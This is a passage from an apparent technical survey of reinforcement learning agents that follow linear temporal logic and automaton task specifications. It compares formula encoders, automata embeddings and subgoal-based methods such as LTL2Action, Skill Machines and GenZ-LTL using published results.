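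A time limit also avoids the impossibility result, because it makes the task finitary. In practice, LetterWorld scores F a this way, as "reach a within 75 steps". The positive half of the theorem then guarantees a learner that needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of states. But a 7×7 grid with randomly placed letters has so many states that this guarantee has no practical use. It also covers only one formula at a time, while a policy for all formulas has to solve each of them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a trained policy satisfies an unseen formula.

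## Reading the whole specification with a neural network

A monitor keeps an exact record of what remains of a task, but the policy is a neural network, which accepts only numbers in a fixed format. One solution is an encoder, a second neural network that turns the entire remaining task into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). The policy receives this vector along with its observation. The encoder learns from rewards, so it isn't guaranteed to handle "until" correctly in an unfamiliar formula.

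### A network shaped like the formula

*Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) builds a different network for every formula. It starts from the formula's syntax tree, which has the main operator at the top and its arguments below. The tree for ¬a U b has U at the top, ¬ and b below it, and a below ¬. Each node becomes a small recurrent network. Nodes for the same operator or proposition share weights across all formulas, so the network for a new formula is a new arrangement of already trained parts.

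At every step, each small network receives its parent's previous state and features of the agent's surroundings, then sends its new state up to the parent. The top node's state determines the action probabilities. There is no monitor, so the recurrent states also have to record how far the agent has got through the task.

The agent isn't given a definition of U ("until"). Kuo and colleagues argue that weight sharing makes up for this, because the same U network has to work in thousands of formulas, and the definition of "until" is what those formulas have in common. They don't prove this intuition, and they test it only through success rates.

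Kuo and colleagues used two environments, Symbol and Craft. Symbol has no map, and the agent has to write a 15-step string over five symbols that satisfies the formula. In Craft, a robot picks up resources and carries them to workshops on a small grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Most random formulas are impossible to satisfy in Craft because the robot needs time to travel, so they replaced each proposition p with "get closer to p until p" and gave the agent its distance to p.

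The table shows the share of formulas that each agent executed without error. Length counts operators and propositions.

| Environment and agent | Training formulas | New, length 1–10 | New, length 10–15 | New, length 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol, tree-shaped network | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Symbol, formula as one vector | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Symbol, no formula | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
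| Craft, tree-shaped network | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Craft, formula as one vector | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Craft, no formula | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The tree-shaped network did best in every column, and its success rate fell only slightly on new formulas of about the same length as those in training. On formulas about twice as long, its success rate in Symbol fell by more than half. When Kuo and colleagues removed the recurrent connections, which give the network its memory, success on the Symbol training formulas dropped from 0.97 to 0.01.

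The agent also generalized better with more training formulas, satisfying 65% of new Symbol formulas of familiar length after training on 1,000 formulas and 90% after training on 10,000. Even 10,000 is a tiny sample, since there are roughly 10¹⁰ formulas of length 10. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to these results and predicted near-perfect generalization at around 24,000 formulas. That prediction is shaky because a logarithmic curve eventually exceeds 100%.

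### Why train an agent that never sees the formula?

The "no formula" agent observes the environment and receives the same rewards, but isn't given the formula that specifies its task. Its score measures how well a single policy can do on a given set of tasks without knowing which one it faces. Kuo and colleagues found that a single string often satisfied most of the formulas when Symbol formulas were generated purely at random. They therefore discarded every formula that more than 0.0001% of strings satisfied, along with formulas that overlapped too much with one another.

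The filter worked well in Symbol, where the full agent scores 0.90 on new formulas of familiar length and the agent without a formula scores 0.15. In Craft, the scores are 0.67 and 0.48. Since an agent without the formula can complete nearly half the Craft tasks, the full agent's 67% success rate is much weaker evidence that it reads the formula than the number alone suggests.

A gap between the two agents shows that the formula influences behaviour in a useful way, but an agent could produce a gap by visiting the propositions the formula mentions and ignoring the operators between them.

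### LTL2Action: encoding only what remains

Kuo and colleagues' network has to interpret the formula and remember the agent's progress. In LTL2Action, Vaezipoor and colleagues leave the remembering to a monitor. Each step goes as follows:

1. The event detectors report which propositions are true, and the monitor progresses and simplifies the formula.
2. A parser turns the result into a syntax tree, and each node starts with a one-hot code for its operator or proposition.
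3. A graph neural network, a kind of network that works on nodes and the links between them, computes a vector for the top node (the root).
4. The policy receives the root's vector together with an encoding of the observation, and chooses an action.

The tree has four types of links, or edges. One type runs from the argument of a one-place operator, such as ¬, to that operator. Two more run to a two-place operator, one from its left argument and one from its right. The fourth links each node to itself. The types matter because the network adds up the messages that arrive at a node. If left and right arguments used the same weights, ¬a U b and b U ¬a would produce the same sum at the root, although they are different tasks.

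In each round of message passing, every node v updates its vector:

x_v ← tanh( Σ_r (1/|N_r(v)|) Σ_{u ∈ N_r(v)} W_r [x_u, c_u] )

Here r runs over the four edge types, N_r(v) is the set of nodes that send messages to v along edges of type r, and W_r is the learned weight matrix for that type. The square brackets join the current 32-number vector of the sending node u to its original code c_u. In ¬a U b, the ¬ node receives information about a in the first round and passes it to U in the second. Information about a proposition therefore takes as many rounds to reach the root as there are edges between them.

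LTL2Action uses eight rounds, so anything more than eight edges below the root has no effect on the vector. Vaezipoor and colleagues did not find this to be a problem. Progression shortens the formula as the agent completes parts of it, and what matters next tends to be near the root.

The limit changes what a test on long formulas can prove. In a sequence such as F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), each goal except the last lies two edges below the one before, so eight rounds reach the first four goals at most. A sequence of 15 goals and a sequence of five therefore give the same root vector if their first four goals agree, unless the simplifier rewrites a formula. The agent can work through the 15 goals without ever reading them all at once, because the monitor deletes completed goals and brings later ones within range.

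The design is still in use. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer encoder with the same four edge types, and the 2026 benchmark suite by Jackermeier and colleagues supports LTL2Action.

### Pretraining in an environment with one state

Learning to read formulas while also learning to move is hard, because a failed episode doesn't show whether the agent misread the formula or moved badly. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore train the encoder first in an environment they call LTLBootcamp. It has a single state, and each action makes one chosen proposition true for one step. Rewards are discounted, so shorter solutions earn more. Given F(a ∧ F b), the best policy picks a and then b. Given ¬a U b, it picks b right away to complete the task, since picking a first would violate the formula.

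The policy attached to the encoder in this environment has only one layer, so the encoder has to do most of the computation. Vaezipoor and colleagues then discard that policy and move the encoder to the real environment, where its training continues. Pretraining sped up learning in both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv.

In later experiments in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), where the agent also has to learn to recognize the propositions, freezing the encoder after pretraining worked better than continuing to update it. The paper's explanation is that a fixed encoder keeps learning stable while the recognition of symbols is still uncertain.

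### How well LTL2Action generalizes

The main tests took place in LetterWorld, on the avoidance and partially ordered tasks. Vaezipoor and colleagues compared graph networks with recurrent encoders, which read the formula symbol by symbol. They also trained three agents for comparison:

- an agent with a memory that never sees the formula;
- an agent that sees the original formula but has a recurrent memory instead of progression;
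- a myopic agent, which learns only whether each proposition would advance the formula, leave it unchanged or make it impossible to satisfy.

The table gives the average total reward over 30 training runs with 100 test episodes each. Total reward is the success rate minus the violation rate. "Deeper" means longer sequences than in training, and "more conjuncts" means more sequences to complete in parallel.

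| Agent | Avoidance: familiar size | Avoidance: deeper | Avoidance: more conjuncts | Partial order: familiar size | Partial order: deeper | Partial order: more conjuncts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent encoder with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
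| Recurrent encoder without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The graph network performed well on deeper formulas. This is unsurprising for partially ordered tasks, because the network processes at most four goals of a sequence at a time. The avoidance result is better evidence that it reads the specification. The avoidance test formulas have six goals, compared with at most three in training, and eight rounds of message passing reach the first four goals with their prohibitions. The part within reach is therefore larger than any single sequence in training, and the network still scored 0.98.

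The same network's score fell to 0.57 on avoidance tasks with a third conjunct, so it satisfied between 57% and 79% of the formulas, depending on how many of the other episodes ended in a violation. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that it had only trained on one or two conjuncts. The tasks are also harder. Formulas with three conjuncts use all 12 letters, as the deeper formulas do, but their three parallel sequences forbid three letters at a time instead of one. The myopic agent, which doesn't read the formula at all, scored 0.58 on the same test. The experiment can't show whether the network failed to interpret three conjuncts or failed to steer around three forbidden letters.

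Without progression, the recurrent encoder did poorly outside its training distribution. Its average on formulas with three conjuncts was −0.35, so it violated more formulas than it satisfied. Even with progression, the recurrent encoder fell to 0.42 and 0.29 on deeper formulas, where the graph network stayed above 0.95.

Total reward doesn't measure how quickly an agent completes a task. On familiar partially ordered tasks, the myopic agent and the pretrained graph network both succeeded every time, but their discounted returns were 0.40 and 0.48. If each agent took the same number of steps in every episode, those returns would correspond to about 15 steps for the myopic agent and 12 for the graph network.

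Vaezipoor and colleagues used only avoidance tasks with one or two goals in ZoneEnv, because longer tasks gave too little reward to learn from. The graph networks solved almost all of these tasks, while the myopic agent and the agent without progression often ran out of time.

### Encoding automata instead of formulas

Cloete and colleagues note that progressed formulas correspond to automaton states, so an encoder can receive the automaton instead of the formula, which changes what the encoder has to learn.

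*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) uses deterministic finite automata (DFAs) to specify tasks. A DFA reads symbols one at a time and accepts when it reaches an accepting state, so it can express only tasks that can be completed in a finite number of steps. Like a reward machine, it can express some tasks that LTL cannot.

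A task may consist of several DFAs that all have to accept. Merging them into one would multiply their sizes, so five automata with ten states each could need 100,000 states. Yalcinkaya and colleagues keep them separate, which takes only 50. Their encoder works on a graph with a node for every state and a node for every transition, labelled with the symbols that trigger it. The edges run backwards, so information about accepting and rejecting states flows towards each automaton's current state and from there to a single "AND" node. This node's vector encodes the whole task. After each step, the monitor moves every automaton to its new state and removes whatever the agent can no longer reach.

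The graph network computes an attention score for each neighbour from the vectors of both nodes and weights the messages by these scores, whereas in LTL2Action the weighting depends only on the edge type.

### Which automata to practise on

There are infinitely many automata, and no distribution over them is neutral. Yalcinkaya and colleagues start from the fact that any path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid subgoals. They generate practice tasks, which they call reach-avoid derived (RAD), in three stages:

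1. Draw a random chain of states, where each state has a symbol that leads to the next state and a symbol that leads to failure. Most other symbols do nothing.
2. Redirect a few randomly chosen transitions, which creates shortcuts, loops and alternative routes.
3. Minimize the automaton, so that no two states do the same job.

The encoder is trained on combinations of up to five such automata, each with at most ten states, in a single-state environment like LTLBootcamp. Yalcinkaya and colleagues call the vectors it produces RAD embeddings.

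The encoder was tested in the single-state environment on kinds of task it had not trained on. Averaged over ten training runs, it completed about 90% or more of the tasks of every kind, and nearly all for most kinds. It also handled combinations of ten automata, twice the training maximum. An older graph network of the type used in LTL2Action generalized almost as well but completed only about 80% of the tasks in two of the harder kinds.

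In LetterWorld, policies with a frozen, pretrained encoder satisfied over 95% of RAD tasks, while policies without pretraining barely learned. One policy trained only on single-stage tasks of the form "reach this, avoid that", up to five at once, then satisfied about 90% of tasks from the full RAD distribution, which includes long sequences. The encoder had already been trained on such sequences, so the result shows how much pretraining can carry over, but not how either part would perform on tasks new to both.

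The results in ZoneEnv were weaker. The agent handled up to ten automata at once if each was short, but did worse when each task had five or more stages. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suspect that the agent ran out of time, because steering a robot takes longer than stepping across a grid.

They also compared their agent with LTL2Action on larger versions of the avoidance and partially ordered tasks. It did about as well on both kinds without special training on either, and it beat an LTL2Action policy on the avoidance tasks that policy had trained on. This suggests that automata are a better input than formulas, but the advantage could also come from the attention mechanism in their graph network or from the pretraining. LTL2Action's encoder was pretrained on a mixture of the two kinds of task before its policy trained on only one of them. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest that the older network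 may have to unlearn part of such a mixture when its weights keep changing.

Automata for tasks that never end need to be handled differently. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) build automata whose states are labelled with structured information about the remaining task, and compute the encoding from these labels. Their method supports all of LTL and builds the automaton as the agent goes along. They report that it scales to complex formulas on which earlier methods fail.

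### What a "provably correct" encoder guarantees

If an encoder gives two different tasks the same vector, no policy can tell them apart. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, designed a training method to rule this out. They define the distance between two automata A and B by

d(A, B) = max over symbols σ of ( |R(A, σ) − R(B, σ)| + γ d(A_σ, B_σ) ),

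where R(A, σ) is the reward for reading σ, and A_σ is what remains of the task afterwards. The distance is 0 exactly when no string of symbols ever earns different rewards in A and B, which means that they are the same task. For "a, then b" and "a, then c", reading a earns nothing in either. Reading b next completes only the first task, so the distance is at least γ.

During training, one network chooses symbols that reveal the difference between two automata, and the encoder adjusts its vectors until the distances between them match the defined distances between the automata. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that an encoder that reaches the optimum gives two automata the same vector if and only if they represent the same task. A policy that receives only the vectors can then perform as well as one that receives the automata themselves.

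The proof assumes that each automaton has a limited number of states, that the network has enough capacity, and that training reaches the optimum. Yalcinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their training algorithm usually reaches it but is not guaranteed to.

They also prove that an agent can learn to follow automata with a number of mistakes polynomial in the number of environment states multiplied by the number of automata. The number of automata is enormous. With 12 symbols and ten states, two of which end the task, there are 10⁹⁶ ways to fill in the transitions, although many describe the same task.

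In the experiments, the encoder was trained on automata with at most ten states. Among sampled automata with up to 20 states, it never gave two the same vector, to an accuracy of 10⁻⁸. This is a weak test of generalization, because even an untrained network usually gives different graphs slightly different vectors. More usefully, policies learned reach-avoid tasks better with this encoder than with the 2024 version, over five training runs. The theorem ensures that the policy has enough information to act correctly on every automaton in the set, but the policy still has to learn how to act on each vector. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the same encoder to teams of agents.

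### What these networks have to learn from samples

LTL2Action represents the operator U to the network as a 1 in a certain position. Only the rewards connect that position to the definition of "until". If a programmer swapped the positions assigned to U and ∧ before training, the network would learn just as well.

What the network learns therefore depends on the formulas it practises on. Vaezipoor and colleagues' grammars never use X or G, and they apply ¬ only to single propositions. If the task were F a ∧ G ¬c, the monitor would track it correctly, but the network would receive a code for G that training had never adjusted. In LTLBootcamp only one proposition is true at a time, so an encoder can't learn there how to pursue F(a ∧ b), which requires both at once. Because the network uses different weights for left and right arguments, it also has to learn from examples that F a ∧ F b and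 F b ∧ F a are the same task.

Automata remove much of this burden because exact algorithms turn all the operators into transitions, and minimization gives equivalent tasks the same automaton apart from the names of its states. The network still has to learn to find a route from the current state to acceptance. In the single-state environment, an ordinary search algorithm would complete every task that can be completed. Yalcinkaya and colleagues' 2024 encoder reached about 90% success on the harder kinds of task there, even though the environment requires no navigation. The network can therefore still make errors in interpreting a task when it receives the task as an automaton.

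### Why progression helps so much

Progression replaces a learned memory and also reduces unfamiliar tasks to familiar ones. After an agent completes three goals of a six-goal avoidance task, the remaining formula has three goals, a size the agent met in training. The formula is therefore unfamiliar only during the first half of the episode. An agent without progression receives the full six-goal formula until the end.

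The same effect adds variety to training. An episode that starts with five goals also gives practice on four, three, two and one, if the agent gets that far. The shorter formulas are easier to complete and yield reward sooner, so the network can learn them first and build on them.

Progression also shortens what the network has to read, as the eight-round limit in LTL2Action shows. Similarly, a LetterWorld policy trained by Yalcinkaya and colleagues in 2024 satisfied over 90% of tasks with up to ten stages, although their encoder's eight rounds cannot reach the accepting state of a ten-stage task.

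Progression seems to help, but the size of the benefit is less certain because Vaezipoor and colleagues compared encoders with and without it only for recurrent networks. A graph network might lose less without progression, since it handles long formulas better, but it would still need some way to track which goals the agent had already reached.

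## Solving one subgoal at a time

Some agents never show the policy the whole specification, so no encoder has to learn from examples how to interpret unfamiliar formulas and automata. An exact algorithm builds the automaton and extracts reach-avoid subgoals from it, as described in the section on monitors. A planner picks a subgoal available in the current automaton state, and the policy receives only that subgoal until the automaton changes state.

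Solving one subgoal at a time makes many unseen tasks familiar, because there are infinitely many formulas but a limited number of subgoals. In ZoneEnv, if the zones don't overlap, a subgoal consists of one colour to reach and any subset of the other three to avoid, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals. An agent can practise each of them thousands of times. A formula with 12 nested goals may be unlike anything in training, but each of its subgoals is one of these 32.

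The number of subgoals still grows quickly with the vocabulary. LetterWorld's 12 letters give 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 subgoals. If the four colours could overlap freely, there would be 16 possible assignments and up to 16 × 2¹⁵ = 524,288 subgoals. The agents GCRL-LTL, Skill Machines and GenZ-LTL differ in how they handle this growth and in how they choose the next subgoal.

### GCRL-LTL: the path most likely to succeed

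*Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) starts from a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a single proposition g and acts to make it true. Training draws g at random and gives a reward of 1 if g is true at the end of the episode. In ZoneEnv the policy therefore has only four tasks to learn. Its value function V(s, g) estimates the expected reward for pursuing g from state s, which is the probability of success when there is no discounting.

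A formula often allows several routes through its automaton. GCRL-LTL compares them using a second network, V(s, gᵢ, gⱼ), which estimates how well the policy would do at reaching gⱼ from gᵢ in the current layout, before the agent has reached either goal. To train this network, Qiu and colleagues' algorithm finds a moment in a recorded trajectory when the agent was at gᵢ and looks up the policy's value for gⱼ at that moment. The network is then trained to predict this value from an earlier state in the same trajectory.

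GCRL-LTL then turns the automaton into a graph and gives each transition from gᵢ to gⱼ the weight −log V(s, gᵢ, gⱼ). Adding these weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed, provided that the estimates are accurate. Take the task F((b ∨ c) ∧ F d), "reach b or c, then d", with these estimates:

| Route | First step | Second step | Both steps | Sum of weights |
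|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then d | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| c, then d | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The search chooses c, although b is easier to reach. The planner isn't myopic, but the policy is, since it receives no information about d while it heads for c.

For tasks that never end, the search looks for a path to an accepting state and a loop from that state back to itself. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, finds the path and the loop with the lowest weight. A candidate's total weight is the weight of the path plus five times the weight of the loop, where five repetitions stand in for infinitely many. The agent then follows the path once and repeats the loop for as long as it runs.

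Qiu and colleagues illustrate the need for weights with a simulated four-legged robot in a building of 16 rooms. The formula requires the robot to visit a series of rooms, with three either-or choices along the way, so eight paths lead to acceptance. Some rooms have obstacles in their centres, so a search without weights could return a path the robot can't complete.

The planner's implementation computes the weights only once, from the first state of the episode, so it doesn't revise its plan if the agent ends up somewhere unexpected. The planner also can't handle a transition that the agent has to make in exactly one step, as in a ∧ X b, unless the agent is already in the right place. The policy is trained to reach goals eventually, so the planner can't control the exact step on which the agent arrives.

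### Avoidance by threshold

The goal-conditioned policy never practises avoiding anything. GCRL-LTL adds avoidance with a rule that it applies at every step. Let Q(s, g, a) be the value of taking action a first and pursuing g afterwards. For the subgoal "reach g while avoiding a set of forbidden propositions", the rule works as follows:

1. Compute V(s, k) for every forbidden proposition k, and select the k with the highest value.
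2. If that value is below a threshold, such as 0.85, ignore the danger and take the action with the highest Q(s, g, a).
3. Otherwise, exclude the action with the highest Q(s, k, a), which leads most directly to k, and take the best remaining action towards g. With continuous motion, add to it the action with the lowest Q(s, k, a), which leads away from k.

The rule has to compare every available action, which is impossible if the robot can steer and accelerate by any amount. Qiu and colleagues therefore pretrain four movement skills (up, down, left and right) for half a million steps each, and the policy chooses among them.

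The rule lets an agent trained on four goals attempt all 32 subgoals, but it uses a poor measure of danger. V(s, k) estimates how likely the agent would be to reach the forbidden zone if it tried to, not how likely it is to enter that zone on the way to g. A robot driving safely alongside yellow may therefore swerve unnecessarily. The rule also considers only one forbidden zone at a time, so it might steer a robot away from yellow and into magenta.

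### Skill Machines: value functions that combine

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also train a separate behaviour for each proposition, but in a form that can be combined exactly using "and", "or" and "not". They motivate this with a robot that has learned to reach buttons, a cylinder and blue regions. None of these behaviours helps it reach a button without crossing blue. With n propositions, there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean conditions that a task might require, which is 256 for three propositions and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten, so an agent can't learn a behaviour for each.

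Their solution is the skill primitive, a value function Q_p(s, g, a) for each proposition p. Here g is a complete description of how the skill could end, such as "at a button, not in blue", rather than a single proposition. The agent has an extra action that ends the skill, and it earns a reward of 1 if p is true at that moment. Stopping in a situation that differs from g counts as a failure in the value for g. The function therefore gives a separate estimate of how promising each action is for each possible ending.

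To combine primitives, the agent applies these operations to their values:

- Q_{p∨q} = max(Q_p, Q_q)
- Q_{p∧q} = min(Q_p, Q_q)
- Q_{¬p} = Q_MAX + Q_MIN − Q_p

Q_MAX is the value function of a task that rewards every ending, and Q_MIN is that of a task that rewards none.

Suppose that an agent has to pick up something that is blue and not square. The nearest blue square is three steps away, the nearest blue circle five, and the nearest purple square two. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the values of the best first action are roughly:

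| Ending g | blue | square | ¬square | blue ∧ ¬square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Purple square | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the highest value over all endings, so it heads for the blue circle. In effect, the operations select the endings that satisfy the condition, and the agent goes to the nearest of them. This selection is explicit in the training algorithm, which learns only Q_MAX and Q_MIN, then builds each Q_p by using Q_MAX for endings that include p and Q_MIN for the rest.

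So far the ending describes only the last moment of the skill, so an agent could cross blue on the way to a button outside it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add a record of which propositions have changed between true and false since the skill began. They call these recorded propositions constraints and give each its own primitive. If the agent starts outside blue, the condition button ∧ ¬blue ∧ ¬changed(blue) means "stop at a button that isn't in blue, without having touched blue on the way". The record resets whenever the reward machine changes state.

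### From a reward machine to a composed policy

The planner has to choose a Boolean condition for each state of the reward machine. It uses value iteration, which repeatedly sets the value of every transition to its reward plus γ times the best value available from the next state, until the values stop changing. Take "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region", or F(button ∧ X F cylinder) ∧ G ¬blue, with γ = 0.9:

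| State | Condition | Next state | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | button ∧ ¬blue | u₁ | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₀ | ¬button ∧ ¬blue | u₀ | 0 | 0.81 |
| u₀ | blue | failed | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | cylinder ∧ ¬blue | done | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ | ¬cylinder ∧ ¬blue | u₁ | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₁ | blue | failed | 0 | 0 |

In each state, the condition with the highest value becomes the target. Conditions with value 0 become prohibitions, because no path from them leads to a reward. This gives one skill per state:

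- in u₀, button ∧ ¬blue ∧ ¬changed(blue);
- in u₁, cylinder ∧ ¬blue ∧ ¬changed(blue).

The skill machine is the reward machine with a skill attached to each state. While the machine is in u₀, the agent forms the first skill by combining its primitives using min and the negation rule, and acts on the result. When the agent reaches a button, the machine moves to u₁ and the agent switches to the second skill. Neither combining primitives nor switching skills involves further training.

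This planner chooses the route with the fewest machine transitions, even if a route with one more transition would be much shorter in the environment. Unlike GCRL-LTL's search, it does not take distances into account.

### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is satisficing, meaning that it reaches an accepting state and so completes the task. The theorem relies on the following assumptions:

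- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and its dynamics are deterministic.
- A labelling function reports the true propositions in every state.
- The specification belongs to a regular language, such as one of the fragments of LTL that convert to reward machines. Its machine gives 1 for accepting transitions and 0 for all others, and at least one trace can complete it.
- In the conditions on the machine's transitions, "not" applies only to single propositions. Any Boolean condition can be rewritten in this form.
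- The skill primitives are exactly optimal, and so is the planner's solution of the reward machine.
- The agent has a constraint available for every proposition.
- The agent can bring about every transition condition from every state of the environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this global reachability.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the fastest solution. Each skill is optimal for its own machine state, but a sequence of optimal skills can be a poor way to do the whole task.

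Global reachability is a strong assumption, and it must hold for the route as well as the destination. If blue regions surrounded every button, a robot outside them could still reach a button, but only by breaking the specification. Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider the assumption less strict than the usual requirement in reinforcement learning that every state be reachable from every other.

They also tested a case where it fails. Their Office Gridworld is a small office with 120 positions, where an agent fetches coffee and mail and has to avoid breaking decorations. They turned one of the places with coffee into a trap that the agent can't leave, and gave the agent the task of taking coffee to the office. The agent chose the nearest coffee, so whenever that was in the trap, it walked in and failed.

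In the other test, the task was to reach the office, but not before reaching coffee. The machine for this task completes at once if coffee and office are true together, so value iteration gives that transition a value of 1 and fetching coffee first only 0.9. The planner therefore gave the agent the subgoal of reaching a place that is both coffee and office. No such place exists, and the agent failed every time.

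The same thing can happen with a formula as ordinary as F(a ∧ F b), whose reward machine has the same shortcut. If a and b are never true together, the planner would choose an impossible target. The sequences in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' experiments mostly take the form F(a ∧ X F b), which avoids the problem. The planner can therefore succeed with one formula and fail completely with another, even when both describe the same task in a given environment.

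### Zero-shot and few-shot results

For the Office Gridworld, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained 11 skill primitives once, for 100,000 steps, and then used them on four tasks, from delivering coffee to a long routine that combines mail, coffee and a patrol of four rooms. The comparison agents trained on the tasks themselves for 400,000 steps. Over 60 runs, the skill machines performed close to optimally from the start. Ordinary Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, never solved the long routine, but a hierarchical method that learns a separate behaviour for each machine transition learned it.

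If near-optimal isn't good enough, the agent can continue to learn on the new task, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call few-shot learning. It learns a task-specific value function Q_T and, apart from occasional random moves, explores by taking the action with the highest

max( γ Q_T, (1 − γ) Q_composed ).

At the start Q_T is 0, so the composed skills determine the agent's actions. With γ = 0.9, the learned values determine them instead once they exceed a ninth of the composed values. These agents performed better at the start than all the comparison agents and reached their final performance sooner. They also learned the optimal policy in both tests that violated the reachability assumption, so the failures there were planning mistakes that experience could correct.

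With neural networks, the primitives are no longer exactly optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply. In a second environment, the agent sees an image and collects coloured shapes, with tasks such as "pick up blue objects or squares, but never blue squares". Average performance over 100 runs was close to optimal, but on the two hardest tasks, small errors in the primitives sometimes added up to a failure. For continuous robot control, Nangue Tasse and colleagues show example trajectories for six tasks but no success rates, so there is little evidence of how reliable the method is there.

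### GenZ-LTL: avoidance as a hard constraint

GenZ-LTL, the agent introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time*, practises reaching and avoiding together. It trains on random subgoals rather than formulas. Each subgoal has one assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid. When the agent completes a subgoal, it gets a new one and continues from where it is. If it reaches an assignment it should avoid, the episode ends.

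The avoid set contains only assignments that lead to an automaton state on none of the accepting paths, after which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula. The agent may still leave the chosen path when doing so is harmless, so GenZ-LTL doesn't need Jackermeier and Abate's learned filter. It also makes sense to treat the avoid set as a hard constraint, which the agent may not violate to make faster progress.

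With a reward of +1 for success and −1 for violation, an agent can learn to risk a violation in order to finish sooner. Suppose a robot can reach its target in 200 steps by a safe route, or in 100 steps by a route with a 5% chance of touching a forbidden zone halfway. With the discount factor of 0.998 used for ZoneEnv, the safe route has a return of 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67. The risky route has an expected return of about 0.95 × 0.82 − 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73, so the agent learns to take it.

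GenZ-LTL keeps the two concerns apart. A safety signal h(s) is 1 if the state s is forbidden under the current subgoal and −1 if not. Alongside the usual value function V_r for reaching the target, the agent learns

V_h(s) = the largest h that the policy will encounter, starting from s.

A policy is safe from s if V_h(s) ≤ 0. Let S_f be the feasible set, which contains all states from which some policy is safe. The objective is to maximize the average of

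V_r(s) if s is in S_f, and −V_h(s) if it isn't,

subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state in S_f. Where a safe policy exists, the agent has to be safe and should be as fast as it can within that limit. Where none exists, it should only minimize the violation. This approach comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes from which states a system can stay out of danger. In the example above, the constraint excludes the risky route.

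S_f is unknown during training, so the algorithm approximates the constraint with a penalty λ(s), which a separate network adjusts for each state. Training raises the penalty where the policy violates the constraint. Because the penalty is only an approximation, the trained agent occasionally violates the constraint, even though the objective treats it as hard.

When several subgoals are available, GenZ-LTL picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h from the current state. This choice is greedy, so GenZ-LTL would take an easy first step even if it leads to a hard second one, whereas GCRL-LTL's search would skip that step.

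### Reducing the observation to "reach" and "avoid"

Once a subgoal is fixed, the policy only needs to know whether each zone is something to reach, something to avoid or irrelevant, not what colour it is. GenZ-LTL therefore rewrites the observation before the policy receives it. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a ring of lidar distances for each colour. GenZ-LTL keeps the ring for the target colour and merges the rings of all forbidden colours by taking the smallest distance in each direction. In LetterWorld, it marks every square as "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

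"Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach green, avoid blue" then become the same problem with the zones swapped. The policy's input also stays the same size regardless of the number of propositions. Without the reduction, *One Subgoal at a Time* encodes the subgoal in |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of propositions, so four colours take 20 bits and 12 letters take 4,108.

The reduction also lets the agent work with new propositions. On tasks with three consecutive reach-avoid subgoals in ZoneEnv layouts with additional colours, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 96% of episodes with four colours in total, 94% with six, 91% with eight and 93% with ten. The policy had nothing new to learn because it never receives colour names, but something outside it has to supply a lidar ring for each new colour and match it to the symbol in the formula.

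The reduction isn't always available. It requires that:

- the observation splits into a part that doesn't depend on the propositions, such as the robot's speed, and a part that does;
- the second part consists of a separate reading for each assignment;
- all these readings come from the same kind of sensor, up to a known transformation such as a rotation;
- there is a way to merge readings that keeps what matters, as the minimum does for distances.

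A specification that mentions both "in the blue zone" and "moving fast" breaks the third condition, because no lidar ring shows speed. *One Subgoal at a Time* describes zero-shot adaptation to new kinds of propositions like this as an open challenge. A camera image isn't divided into separate readings, so a perception system would first have to label its parts. When the reduction can't be used, the policy has to receive the encoded subgoal with the full observation, and the number of combinations it has to learn is again exponential.

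### Giving up on a subgoal

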